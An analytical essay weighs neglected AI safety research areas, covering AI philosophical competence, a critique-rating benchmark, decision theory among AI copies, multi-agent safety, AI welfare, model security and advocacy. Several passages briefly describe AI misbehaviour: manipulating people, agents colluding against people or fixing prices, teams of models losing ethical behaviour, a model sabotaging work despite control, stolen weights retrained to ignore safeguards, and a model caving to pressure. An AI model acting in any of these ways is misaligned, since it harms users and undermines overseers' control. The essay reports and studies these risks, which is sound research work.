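Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to train AI on philosophical questions without knowing the answers. In the first, an "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Recognising good philosophy is usually easier than producing it, so the graders should be able to train a system somewhat better than themselves. That system then grades the next one, and so on.

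Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ladder might fail. Ideal Kantian and utilitarian philosophers might be equally skilled and still never agree, and at some level the ability to recognise better philosophy could run out. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards to the next, those standards would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

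The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the best performers. This solves the grading problem if good reasoning is much the same in every field. It could fail in ethics if finding the right answer depends on starting with the right moral intuitions, because a system could forecast elections accurately without them. It also requires superintelligent systems, so it can't help with decisions that people make before such systems exist.

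How much philosophy resembles other subjects is disputed. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers Williamson's view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. If he is right, methods that succeed in other sciences are more likely to work in philosophy. But for those methods to transfer, philosophy would also have to resemble other sciences in how people recognise success, and philosophers have nothing as reliable as a mathematical proof.

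Dai also expects companies to put more money into technical ability than philosophical ability, because technical ability is what customers pay for. AI systems could then be even worse at philosophy, relative to their technical skill, than people are.

### What the tests measure

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant test so far in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They are interested in questions with no accessible right answer and no agreed method, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. They think people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on the conclusion. For example, a utilitarian can admit that the trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one, raises a sensible objection to utilitarianism.

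The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 overall, and separately for qualities such as clarity and how well it attacked its target. Language models also scored the critiques. The main measure is how often a model puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater scored further apart.

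| Judge | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Models with greater general ability mostly did better, which is some evidence that philosophical judgement improves along with other abilities. But extended thinking, which greatly helps models with mathematics and programming, made no clear difference. It slightly helped Opus and slightly hurt Sonnet, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers mainly train this kind of thinking on problems with checkable answers, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy. Dai would predict this pattern, although all these models are now more than a year old.

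One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is" with this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 scored this critique 0.9, but three experts scored it between 0 and 0.05, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should.

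The experts still did better than the best model. On a second measure, which compares scores directly, Oesterheld's scores had an average error of 0.139 against Cooper's on 209 critiques that both had rated. GPT-5's error was 0.208. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance, and newer models may have closed the gap.

Their results also suggest that people can grade philosophy without agreeing on the answers. Four to six raters scored a sample of 52 critiques, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained, but a less like-minded group might have agreed less. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model can do well on the dataset largely by predicting her opinions. It could also do well by using differences in style to predict ratings, since critiques written by AI tend to be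 weak and the team's own long ones are almost always strong.

Other tests cover related skills. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tasks, such as finding the arguments in a text and generating new ones. Of the five skills it covers, models were worst at judging the quality of arguments. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand theories about the nature and sources of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. Good tests are still scarce. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of AI across academic subjects, lists Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, among its philosophy benchmarks, though it acknowledges that the library has no explicit test tasks.

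None of these tests measures progress on open philosophical questions. A model could judge familiar objections perfectly but never produce an important new one. Researchers could partly address this by training a model only on texts from before 1963 and seeing whether it produced the counterexamples Edmund Gettier published that year to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. This would still test for an advance that philosophers already recognise. The best evidence on original work is currently informal. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates.

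### How far philosophy could fall behind

AI could be good at philosophy and still leave people with more unanswered questions than before. Suppose new technology raises two serious philosophical questions a year and philosophers settle one, so the backlog grows by one a year. If AI makes technological progress ten times faster and philosophical progress three times faster, the backlog grows by 17 a year. Even if AI makes both ten times faster, the backlog grows by ten a year.

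Shah thought the relevant issue was whether AI would help technology more than philosophy. He expected advanced AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, and guessed that philosophy might even gain more because so much philosophical writing is online. Dai replied that there are probably at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers, and that scientists can also check ideas against experiments. AI's success with mathematical proofs since then is weak evidence about fields without checkable answers. Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Forethought about whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

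A growing backlog of unanswered questions can do harm only when someone has to act on one of them. A company running millions of copies of a model has to decide whether it may delete them, which could matter a great deal if they have experiences. A legislature might face the opposite risk if it gave every copy a vote. If it later concluded that the copies had no interests, the copies could outvote any attempt to reverse the decision.

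The first item in Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) is decision theory for AI, the study of how an AI should choose what to do. One standard dispute is whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. This rarely matters much for people, but AI systems may often deal with copies of themselves.

Suppose two rival countries each use a copy of the same model to manage a military crisis. Each copy can hold back or escalate. The table shows how good each outcome is for the country whose copy is choosing.

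| This copy's choice | Other copy holds back | Other copy escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Escalate | 4 | 1 |

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that will cause the best results. Neither copy can affect what the other does, and escalating is better by one point either way, so both escalate and each country gets 1. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the copies are certain to choose alike, one holding back means the other will too, so both hold back and each country gets 3. If evidential decision theory is correct, an AI that follows causal decision theory loses two thirds of the available value.

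An AI can also make the opposite mistake and treat a very different system as its copy. It will then hold back while its opponent escalates, and get nothing. A system from a different developer may be less likely to make the same choice. If p is the probability that it does, then by evidential reasoning holding back is worth 3p on average and escalating is worth 4 − 3p, so holding back is better only if p is more than two thirds.

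An AI might partly correct such an error by itself. A causal decision theorist that expected to meet its future copies could see the benefit of changing its decision rule so that they would cooperate. It would see no benefit in cooperating with a system that had copied it before the change, because nothing it did now could affect that copy. People could also order both systems to hold back. The error is therefore most dangerous when AI systems act too fast for people to intervene, or when people have given them irrevocable authority.

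Manipulation is a more immediate example. Carlsmith thinks most philosophical questions can wait for help from AI, but he makes an exception for what counts as manipulating someone. A very capable AI may find ways of changing minds that people can't understand, so it will have to apply the concept of manipulation to new cases itself, in a way that people would endorse. This problem is hard to postpone because any AI that helps people solve it will already be in a position to manipulate them.

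Dai has a related worry about corrigible AI. When such an AI is unsure what its overseer would want, it may have to ask, but the question itself could distort the overseer's values. Shah suggested that the AI could first help develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back risky questions until it was ready. That would work only if helping with the theory didn't itself influence the overseer in the wrong way.

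### Whether a good future needs the answers

Perhaps people don't need to get most of these questions right. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested that finding the best possible future might take thousands of years of philosophy, but that a pretty good one might need much less. Dai accepted that there was "a significant chance" of this but thought it unwise to rely on it. The commenter then agreed that philosophy deserved more effort because a lot of value could be at stake, but didn't agree that a decent future was hopeless without it.

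Another commenter suggested that AI alignment might succeed without resolving every philosophical difficulty, and compared it to quantum electrodynamics. This theory of how light and matter interact makes extremely precise predictions even though its mathematical foundations are still in doubt. The comparison shows that a field can advance without secure foundations. But physicists knew that the theory worked because they could test its predictions, which philosophers can't do.

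Carlsmith argues that people need to take the next few steps well, but don't have to know now where those steps will lead. People needn't solve ethics or even know which procedure would solve it. Many philosophical mistakes matter little. For example, someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, but the features that make the case doubtful may also make it less important. On his view, people should worry about mistakes that permanently put humanity on the wrong path.

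This means people need to do much less philosophy before advanced AI arrives. But they must still recognise permanent mistakes in advance, which can itself require philosophy. For example, someone certain that no computer could ever be conscious won't see any danger in a law that lets companies treat digital minds as property forever.

One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objected to the subject itself. The commenter considered metaphilosophy so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up there, and feared that it could occupy talented people forever without producing anything useful. The commenter also thought that people do best with quick feedback from reality, and so expected to learn more by building a company. Reducing the risk of extinction seemed more urgent to the commenter too. Dai found it hard to see which philosophical questions running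 a company would answer. He was also not convinced that extinction was the worst danger, since people might survive into a terrible future run by AI that was aligned only in a narrow sense.

The same commenter doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai thought this possible and wanted more people to study it. Another reader argued that early work would then be more important, because an AI can't discover which method people should use if none is objectively right. Letting the AI choose would mean accepting whatever habits of reasoning its training happened to produce, so people would first have to decide which methods they endorse.

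Carlsmith takes a similar view, which is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will eventually know how people would extend their concepts to new cases, but getting AI to extend them the same way is harder. A superintelligent system could describe faultlessly how people would think about manipulation and still follow a different standard itself. Tests that measure only skill, such as ranking critiques, would miss that difference.

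### Solving philosophy, improving AI and delaying choices

People who call for more philosophical work may want to solve philosophical problems, make AI better at solving them, or delay irreversible choices. An individual researcher can contribute much more to some of these aims than to others.

The chances of solving metaphilosophy before advanced AI arrives look poor. Dai wrote in 2023 that he wasn't making much progress on it by himself. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes his most ambitious hope as a formal method for making philosophical progress that people could program into an AI. Dai has also written that a fully satisfying solution would have to be so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it, a standard that almost nothing in philosophy has met.

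Few people have tried, though, and their reasons for not trying are only partly discouraging. Dai described the views of four people he knew, none of whom, by his account, had tried the problem and found it hopeless. One expected the first advanced AI to let humans upload their minds to computers and leave the philosophy to the uploads. Another had an idea for making AI good at philosophy and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to publish or discuss it. The third thought about metaphilosophy only in the background, and the fourth considered it important and too neglected but was better suited to other work.

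Narrower problems look more promising. A commenter sorted the problems in Dai's 2019 list by whether work on them was likely to be productive. The commenter included decision theory, because good work on its smaller questions can lead to powerful results even without a general solution, but excluded metaphilosophy and the nature of normativity. Another commenter proposed different topics, including clarifying what it means for a system to have goals and carefully examining the assumption that people can supervise difficult reasoning by breaking it into small steps. A philosopher could finish a useful paper on either of these without solving metaphilosophy.

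Improving AI's philosophical competence is also practical work. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset with only six raters, and a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Philosophers with other outlooks could add ratings to show how much the scores depend on the rater. Philosophers could also test whether models apply a concept such as manipulation to strange cases as thoughtful people would, and whether the models keep to that standard when they act. The main risk is that people will trust AI too much. Hardly anyone would let today's models settle a moral question for them, but governments might hand over decisions too early to an unreliable model that sounded wise.

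Delaying irreversible choices would help whether or not AI turns out to be good at philosophy, because it gives people and AI more time. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested never acting irreversibly on a philosophical answer, and accepted that this might mean giving up enormous benefits. Dai prefers a pause in AI development. No researcher can bring that about alone, but a philosopher and a lawyer could identify which decisions about AI would be hardest to undo and draft rules that expire unless renewed. For example, a ten-year limit on any law about the legal status of digital minds would let a legislature act now without first deciding what consciousness is.

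## Comparing philosophical work with other neglected areas

Someone who accepts that AI developers need better answers to philosophical questions can still doubt that another philosopher would do more good than another mathematician, security engineer or lobbyist. A comparison has to start with how many people already do philosophical work, and that number depends heavily on which people are included.

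### How many people do philosophical work

A narrow count covers people at AI companies and safety organisations who work on alignment targets or on making AI better at philosophy. The companies don't publish figures, and Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote about the hiring of philosophers for *The Economist*, couldn't get good numbers. In WEKU's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), he said that the philosophers seem to hold fairly senior posts and that they write documents such as Anthropic's constitution.

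The most useful public list is Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). It names five philosophers at Google DeepMind and five at Anthropic, including Harvey Lederman, who announced in July that he was joining to work on "alignment and character". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds a sixth at Google DeepMind, Henry Shevlin. Forethought had 15 staff in mid-2026, according to its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager*. The table includes a third of them, an assumed share, because Forethought studies unrelated subjects as well as the character of AI models.

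| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Named philosophers at Anthropic | 5 |
| Named philosophers at Google DeepMind | 6 |
| Forethought (a third of its staff) | 5 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute (2025) | 3 |
| Total | 19 |

The total probably includes some company philosophers who work on other things, but it also leaves people out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said of philosophers that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The table includes nobody from OpenAI, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing ChatGPT's rules, according to The Week. If 300 philosophers spent a week each on the rules, they contributed about six researcher-years.

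Other philosophers work part-time for AI companies. One described the job in a comment on the Daily Nous list, and another said she did the same. They give a model a moral dilemma, challenge the weak points in its argument, and send the company a report on its reasoning. No headcount includes these philosophers, although they are working on philosophical competence.

In a 2025 review of the field, Arb Research estimated the staffing of many technical research agendas. Four of these agendas are close to the normative question, including one on how to align AI with people whose values differ. Together they have 20 to 40 FTEs, though some researchers appear under more than one agenda. Adding 40 brings the narrow count to 59. Arb acknowledges that its review mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so it probably misses some philosophers too.

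A wide count of philosophical work also includes academic AI ethics. The next table compares philosophical work with interpretability under four definitions. The last column shows how many times as much good a newcomer would do in philosophical work as in interpretability, if both areas were equally important and tractable and had logarithmic returns.

| What counts as philosophical work | Philosophical work | Interpretability | Relative value of a newcomer |
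|---|---|---|---|
| Named staff | 19 people | 122 FTEs | 6.4 |
| Named staff plus the four agendas | up to 59 people | 122 FTEs | 2.1 |
| Papers on normative and philosophical foundations (Silva) | 313 papers | 761 papers | 2.4 |
| All papers purely about AI ethics (Roytburg and Miller) | 2,959 papers | 761 papers (Silva) | 0.26 |

Under the narrowest definition, a newcomer would do about six times as much good in philosophical work as in interpretability, while under the widest they would do about four times as much good in interpretability. The change in definition alone shifts the ratio by a factor of 25. The last row is approximate because Roytburg and Miller covered different conferences from Silva, but a more careful match is unlikely to remove such a large gap.

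The right definition depends on what the newcomer would do. Most AI ethics papers don't help anyone understand how an AI should reason about philosophy, so someone who plans to work on metaphilosophy should use the narrow count. Ethicists, economists and political theorists already study fair ways of combining people's preferences, so someone who plans to work on that should use something closer to the wide count.

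Universities are hiring more philosophers to work on AI. *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026) searched the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for academic philosophy posts. The share that mentioned AI rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025, though each year's figure may be off by perhaps 10–15% of its value. Since 2015, more than half of these posts have been junior, which suggests that departments expect the subject to last. But the search covered every area of philosophy that touches AI, from logic to the philosophy of mind, so most of the new posts may have little to do with alignment.

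Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, which summarises a *New York Times* feature, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers sees more demand than supply for philosophers with AI training. If he is right, a donor who pays for another post will often just move a philosopher from one employer to another, whereas a philosopher who learns enough about AI to fill such a post adds someone to the field.

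Even a few philosophers inside a company can have a lot of influence. At Anthropic, a small team changed the moral theory behind Claude, a widely used product. Amanda Askell oversees Claude's 23,000-word constitution. The first version set out principles from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to Humanists Australia, the present version is closer to Aristotle's virtue ethics, and aims to give Claude a good character so that it can cope with unfamiliar situations.

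But these philosophers answer to their employers' investors. The Week reports fears that companies hire philosophers to look responsible ("ethics-washing") and that the research becomes an extension of marketing. A company philosopher can improve a constitution, but would find it harder to argue in public that no company should write one alone. Only eight of the 19 people in the narrow count work outside the large companies, so counting all 19 overstates how much independent work there is.

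### Agent foundations and other theory

The 2025 staff list has 122 FTEs in interpretability and eight in agent foundations. If the two areas are equally important, and the same effort brings the same progress in each, one more researcher in agent foundations achieves

- 122 ÷ 8 ≈ 15 times as much under logarithmic returns
- √(122 ÷ 8) ≈ 4 times as much under square-root returns

Agent foundations loses this advantage if its importance multiplied by its tractability is less than a fifteenth of interpretability's under logarithmic returns, or less than about a quarter under square-root returns. For example, it would lose the advantage if it were a quarter as important and a quarter as tractable as interpretability under logarithmic returns, or half as important and half as tractable under square-root returns.

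A difference this large is quite possible, but the available ratings don't show one. Critch scored interpretability at 8 for helpfulness and agent foundations at 3. If we treat those scores as a ratio, which he doesn't claim they are, the advantage of agent foundations falls to about 6 times under logarithmic returns and 1.5 times under square-root returns. The 2025 expert survey ranked both decision theory and embedded agency slightly above feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability.

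A strong argument for theory is that testing can't give enough assurance about systems that act on an enormous scale. Critch imagines AI systems performing some operation a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of those operations ends in disaster, we would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. A developer would need about five million trials without a failure to show this by testing alone with 95% confidence. The trials would also have to match real conditions, which will keep changing as AI spreads.

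Resolution, the new organisation with the $160 million grant, wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. One kind is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to bring it closer to meeting those assumptions.

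Resolution combines theory with automation because AI systems can now run experiments and do mathematics at a high level, which makes it more important to distinguish real progress from apparent progress. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and experiments expose nine out of ten bad ones. Experiments alone would leave 90 bad ideas alongside the 100 good ones. If theory independently exposes nine out of ten of the remaining bad ideas, only nine are left.

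The example assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons, which may not be true. A wrong definition could make both the proof and the experiment misleading, and Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says automated research may not work in time, and it identifies no single approach as highly likely to succeed. It also says no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. This is a serious objection, because a theorem about idealised agents can protect people only if developers can use it.

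Theory may also soon stop being neglected. Agent foundations and the staff list's separate category for theory had 12 FTEs combined in 2025, and Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 within about two years. If they all worked on theory and nobody else joined either area, theory would have 52 to 92 people and interpretability 122. Assuming logarithmic returns, a newcomer's advantage in theory over interpretability would fall from about 10 times to between 1.3 and 2.3 times. The British government's Alignment Project also has 60 projects and £27 million in total funding, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, though only part of it goes to theory.

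These forecasts probably overstate the growth. Some of Resolution's first researchers come from Timaeus, which is under interpretability in the staff list, and others will run experiments. Resolution lists agent foundations as an area it finds exciting, but it hasn't promised to hire anyone for it. It also doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it may attract experienced researchers who would otherwise have mentored them elsewhere. A mathematician who has just finished a doctorate could therefore struggle to find a mentor even if theory is well funded.

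### Many people and many AI systems

Critch thinks that aligning one AI system with one person is not enough to keep humanity safe. His argument has five steps:

1. Once companies can align a very powerful AI system with its user, they will be under strong economic, social and political pressure to sell it.
2. Many people and institutions will therefore have such systems.
3. The systems will act for different owners, and together they will make the world too fast and complicated for people to follow.
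4. People will need algorithms to hold the other algorithms to account.
5. Someone has to decide what those algorithms should enforce, and computational social choice is the most mature field that studies such decisions.

Critch accepts that he could be wrong about the second step. Companies already keep some of their strongest models to themselves for long periods, and if one company or government kept control of the most powerful systems, the problem would look more like the abuse of power. Well-aligned AI advisers might also help their owners cooperate. Critch strongly opposes leaving the design of collective decisions to AI, because people who haven't studied the subject couldn't check whether the AI's answers were reasonable.

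Recent experiments support his more general point that safe systems can fail together. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single Claude models with teams of the same models, and found that the teams didn't automatically keep the good behaviour that training had given each model. One likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem for another. Großmann describes similar work on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations of several models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. In another study, changing the order in which the models interacted could substantially change the group's decision. Großmann notes that none of these studies showed that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with.

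The experiments also suggest that some of these failures are easy to fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, putting one model in charge of safety and giving the team a shared document of safety requirements was enough. A company that sells teams of AI agents has good reason to make such changes, so a newcomer working on them would mostly do what the company would have done anyway. The study used only Claude models, but other developers could easily try the same fixes.

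Companies have much less reason to solve problems between agents that belong to different owners, because nobody is responsible for the whole system. A purchasing agent and a sales agent could each serve its own company well while together fixing prices at their customers' expense. Casper and Mindermann say that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competitors or adversaries, although earlier research on multi-agent learning shows that training can make cooperation more reliable. But agents trained to cooperate well with each other could also collude against people.

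Few researchers connect the technical and social sides of the problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked for themes that join AI safety and AI ethics, and found six papers on multi-agent safety, fewer than for any other theme. The 2025 staff list has 11 FTEs in multi-agent alignment, and Arb estimates 20 to 25 for two similar agendas.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million. That would pay for about 20 people for two years, almost tripling the staff on the 2025 list. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which describes the same call, says that most current uses involve a team of agents working for a single owner. Projects on agents with different owners are therefore a better choice for funders who want to support neglected work, because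 companies are less likely to take them on.

### AI welfare

AI welfare has hardly any conference papers. Posts and comments on Daily Nous name Robert Long and Patrick Butlin at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, and Geoff Keeling at Google. Nobody has published a headcount, but if ten people work on it full-time, a newcomer would add about 12 times as much value as in interpretability, according to the formula.

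The case for philosophical work on whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally rests on how many such systems there could be. Suppose companies run a billion copies of a model, with a 1% chance that the copies have experiences that matter as much as a person's. The expected stakes then equal the wellbeing of ten million people. If the chance is one in a million, they equal the wellbeing of only a thousand people, so the argument depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

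Current research methods show how difficult it is to tell whether an AI model feels anything. Anthropic asked Eleos for an independent welfare evaluation of a Claude model, and Humanists Australia reports that Long's team at Eleos interviewed it. To test whether the model would keep to a considered opinion under pressure, Long insisted that Ringo Starr was the best Beatle and that any other answer was self-censorship. The model gave in and praised Ringo's drumming. A newer model refused to change its answer. The difference shows that developers can train a model to resist pressure, but it is almost no evidence about whether either model feels anything.

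Misplaced empathy for chatbots could also do harm. A commenter on Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), a post about the same newspaper feature, objected to encouraging people to empathise with chatbots, fearing lasting damage to human relationships. The commenter cited a survey in which 35% of children and teenagers said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a real friend. This is a reason for companies to be careful about what they tell users, but not a reason to avoid research that might show whether the empathy is misplaced.

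Because there is no agreed test for experience, doubling the effort on AI welfare could easily solve less than a twelfth as much of the problem as doubling the effort on interpretability. That would cancel AI welfare's advantage if the two areas were equally important. The most promising projects don't require a theory of consciousness, such as working out which cheap precautions a company could take while the question remains open.

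### Securing models and infrastructure

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. A thief with enough skill and computing power can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, whatever values its developers gave it. Weak security could therefore undo progress in every other area. Resolution expects companies to withhold their most advanced models from organisations that can't protect them, so better security could also help outside researchers get access to these models.

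Five organisations on the 2025 staff list specialise in AI security, with 21 FTEs between them. By that count, the area is only slightly larger than agent foundations and multi-agent alignment combined. But the list leaves out security teams at AI companies and cloud providers, which probably do most AI security work.

The main objection is that these companies will pay for security anyway, since their leaders can easily understand the danger of theft and a stolen model costs its developer money. But a company has no commercial reason to spend enough to protect everyone else. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion, the company will ignore most of the benefit of preventing it. Neglect is most likely where the attacker is a foreign government, because defending against one is expensive and no company can do it alone. A security engineer may do more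 good in this area than in any other compared here, but few philosophers or pure mathematicians could do the work.

### Challenges from outside alignment research

Some of the best opportunities may lie outside alignment. In 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to find neglected projects across AI safety and governance. His three-month review concentrated on political advocacy about extinction risk and on the effects of advanced AI on animals.

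Dickens set technical research aside mainly because it gets considerably more money than policy work. He also thought other people were better qualified to identify neglected technical ideas, and that several funders were already asking for them. These are good reasons for him not to spend his three months on technical research, but weaker reasons for a mathematician to leave the field. He accepts that some technical areas may be underfunded, but he didn't try to find out which.

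His case for advocacy is that research reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it. Legislators are more likely to sponsor a bill if someone gives them a finished draft, and he found very few people writing such drafts. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. AI companies also lobby against safety regulation, so some of the advocates' effort only offsets that lobbying.

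Whether advocacy looks neglected depends on the comparison. Organisations that the 2025 staff list classes as advocacy have 79 FTEs, about an eighth of the technical total but ten times as many as agent foundations. As with philosophy, a narrower definition makes the area several times smaller. Dickens names seven organisations that talk to policymakers about extinction risk, and says that some of them have at most one full-time person doing it.

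Dickens takes seriously the risk that advocacy will backfire. He thinks talking about how important AI is has encouraged people to build it, so he recommends that advocates emphasise the danger instead. He found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but he says he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and he doesn't know why. A funder should find out their reasons before spending heavily on advocacy.

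His argument about time is more persuasive. In 2025 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25–75% and complained that most safety work would produce benefits only over two decades or more. A year of rapid progress has since strengthened this objection to slow research of any kind.

Dickens applies this argument directly to AI welfare, moral error and similar problems, which he considers extremely important and more neglected than misalignment. In his view, if advanced AI can help people solve these problems, there is little benefit in working on them now. If it can't, perhaps because early decisions lock in bad values, people have almost no hope of solving them in time. Early work is worthwhile only if there is enough time to succeed but not enough to wait for AI's help. He thinks this scenario is unlikely because it is so specific, but says he gave it little thought.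 He would rather slow AI development, which would help with all of these problems at once.

This argument is strong against trying to complete metaphilosophy or a theory of consciousness before advanced AI arrives, but much weaker against work that can help without solving the whole problem. Anthropic has already rewritten its constitution along different philosophical lines, so a philosopher who finds a serious flaw in the present text might see it corrected in the next version. Dickens also suggests making it more likely that people can use AI to solve these problems later, and philosophers can help by identifying which decisions must stay reversible.

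In his case for animals, he supposes there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human values won't also be good for animals. Work on AI and animals receives less than 5% of AI safety resources, according to the review's summary. If we treat the problem as a fifth as important as AI safety and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar spent on it does at least 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times as much good as one spent on AI safety.

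The step from a 20% chance of a bad outcome to a fifth of the importance is weak because it assumes that a bad outcome for animals would be about as terrible as the disasters that AI safety tries to prevent. Some people would consider it far worse, because of the number of animals, and others much less bad. The calculation also assumes that extra work could change the outcome as easily as other safety work can. Dickens himself doubts that current training methods will still work on superintelligent AI, and if they don't, training a model to be kind to animals will fail too.

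One of his projects is to persuade companies to consider animals in their training methods and constitutions. People at AI companies told him that this isn't too difficult, and one leading developer already uses an animal-welfare benchmark. The project is also work on alignment targets, because it concerns what AI systems should value. Unlike most proposals from philosophers, it has a clear way to affect how models are trained.

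### The candidates side by side

| Candidate | Present effort | Likely future effort | Best argument | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical work | About 20 people, or up to 60 with related agendas; about 3,000 papers if all AI ethics counts | Growing at companies and universities | Developers are already choosing values for AI, and bad choices could last | Answers may come too late, and are hard to check |
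| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 FTEs | Perhaps 50–90 by 2028 | Tests can't give enough assurance about systems that act millions of times | Real models may not meet the assumptions behind the proofs |
| Many people and many AI systems | 11 FTEs, or up to 25 on a broader estimate | About 30 if one funding call pays for 20 more | Systems that are safe alone can fail together | Companies will probably fix the easier failures themselves |
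| AI welfare | A handful of people | Unclear | Enormous numbers of AI systems might have experiences | Nobody has an agreed test for experience |
| Securing models and infrastructure | 21 FTEs at specialist organisations, and probably far more inside companies | High, because companies need it | Theft can undo other safety work | Much of it will happen anyway |
| Policy advocacy (outside alignment) | 79 FTEs, but far fewer who talk to policymakers about extinction | Unclear, with companies lobbying on the other side | Research helps only if someone acts on it | It could backfire |
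| AI and animals (mostly outside alignment) | Less than 5% of AI safety resources | Unclear | Very little effort for the size of the possible harm | Training may not carry over to more powerful AI |

Theory has the least certain future, because most of its expected growth depends on whether one organisation, Resolution, can hire the people it wants. A donor could wait a year to see how many theorists it recruits, but a student choosing a doctorate can't. The student should ask whether their particular theoretical question would still interest them, and still need work, if 80 more people joined the field.

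Funders would also learn of failures sooner in some of these areas than in others. Within a year or two, they can see whether legislators sponsored a draft bill or whether a safety method worked on a team of agents. Work on alignment targets rarely gives such clear feedback. Small trial grants are therefore a good way to explore advocacy or multi-agent safety, but in philosophy they will be informative only if the project has a result someone can check, such as a flaw in a published constitution that its developer agrees to fix.

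## Where comparisons between research areas break down

A ranking of research areas can mislead even when its headcounts are accurate and its categories are sensible. Scoring each area separately ignores how one area's results depend on another's. The scores also vary with the disaster an evaluator expects, and errors in them tend to push poorly understood areas to the top. An area that is a good choice for a foundation with $50 million may also be a bad one for a philosopher choosing what to work on.

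### Areas that depend on each other

Suppose a good outcome requires both a working method of giving an AI system a target and a good target to give it. If the method has a 30% chance of being ready in time, the target has a 60% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Raising the method's chance by one percentage point brings this to 18.6%, while raising the target's chance by one point brings it to 18.3%. A one-point increase for the method therefore adds twice as much, regardless of how many people work on each.

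Headcounts still affect how hard it is to gain a point. Suppose an extra researcher adds 0.01 points to the method's chance but 0.05 points to the target's, because fewer people have studied targets. The target researcher does 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 points of good, and the method researcher does 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so dependence reduces the target researcher's advantage from 5 times to 2.5 times.

Other areas are closer to substitutes. A company could prevent a model from sabotaging its work either through alignment training, so that the model doesn't try, or through control, so that any attempt fails. With the same two probabilities, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72%.

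| | Both areas must succeed | Either area is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 18% | 72% |
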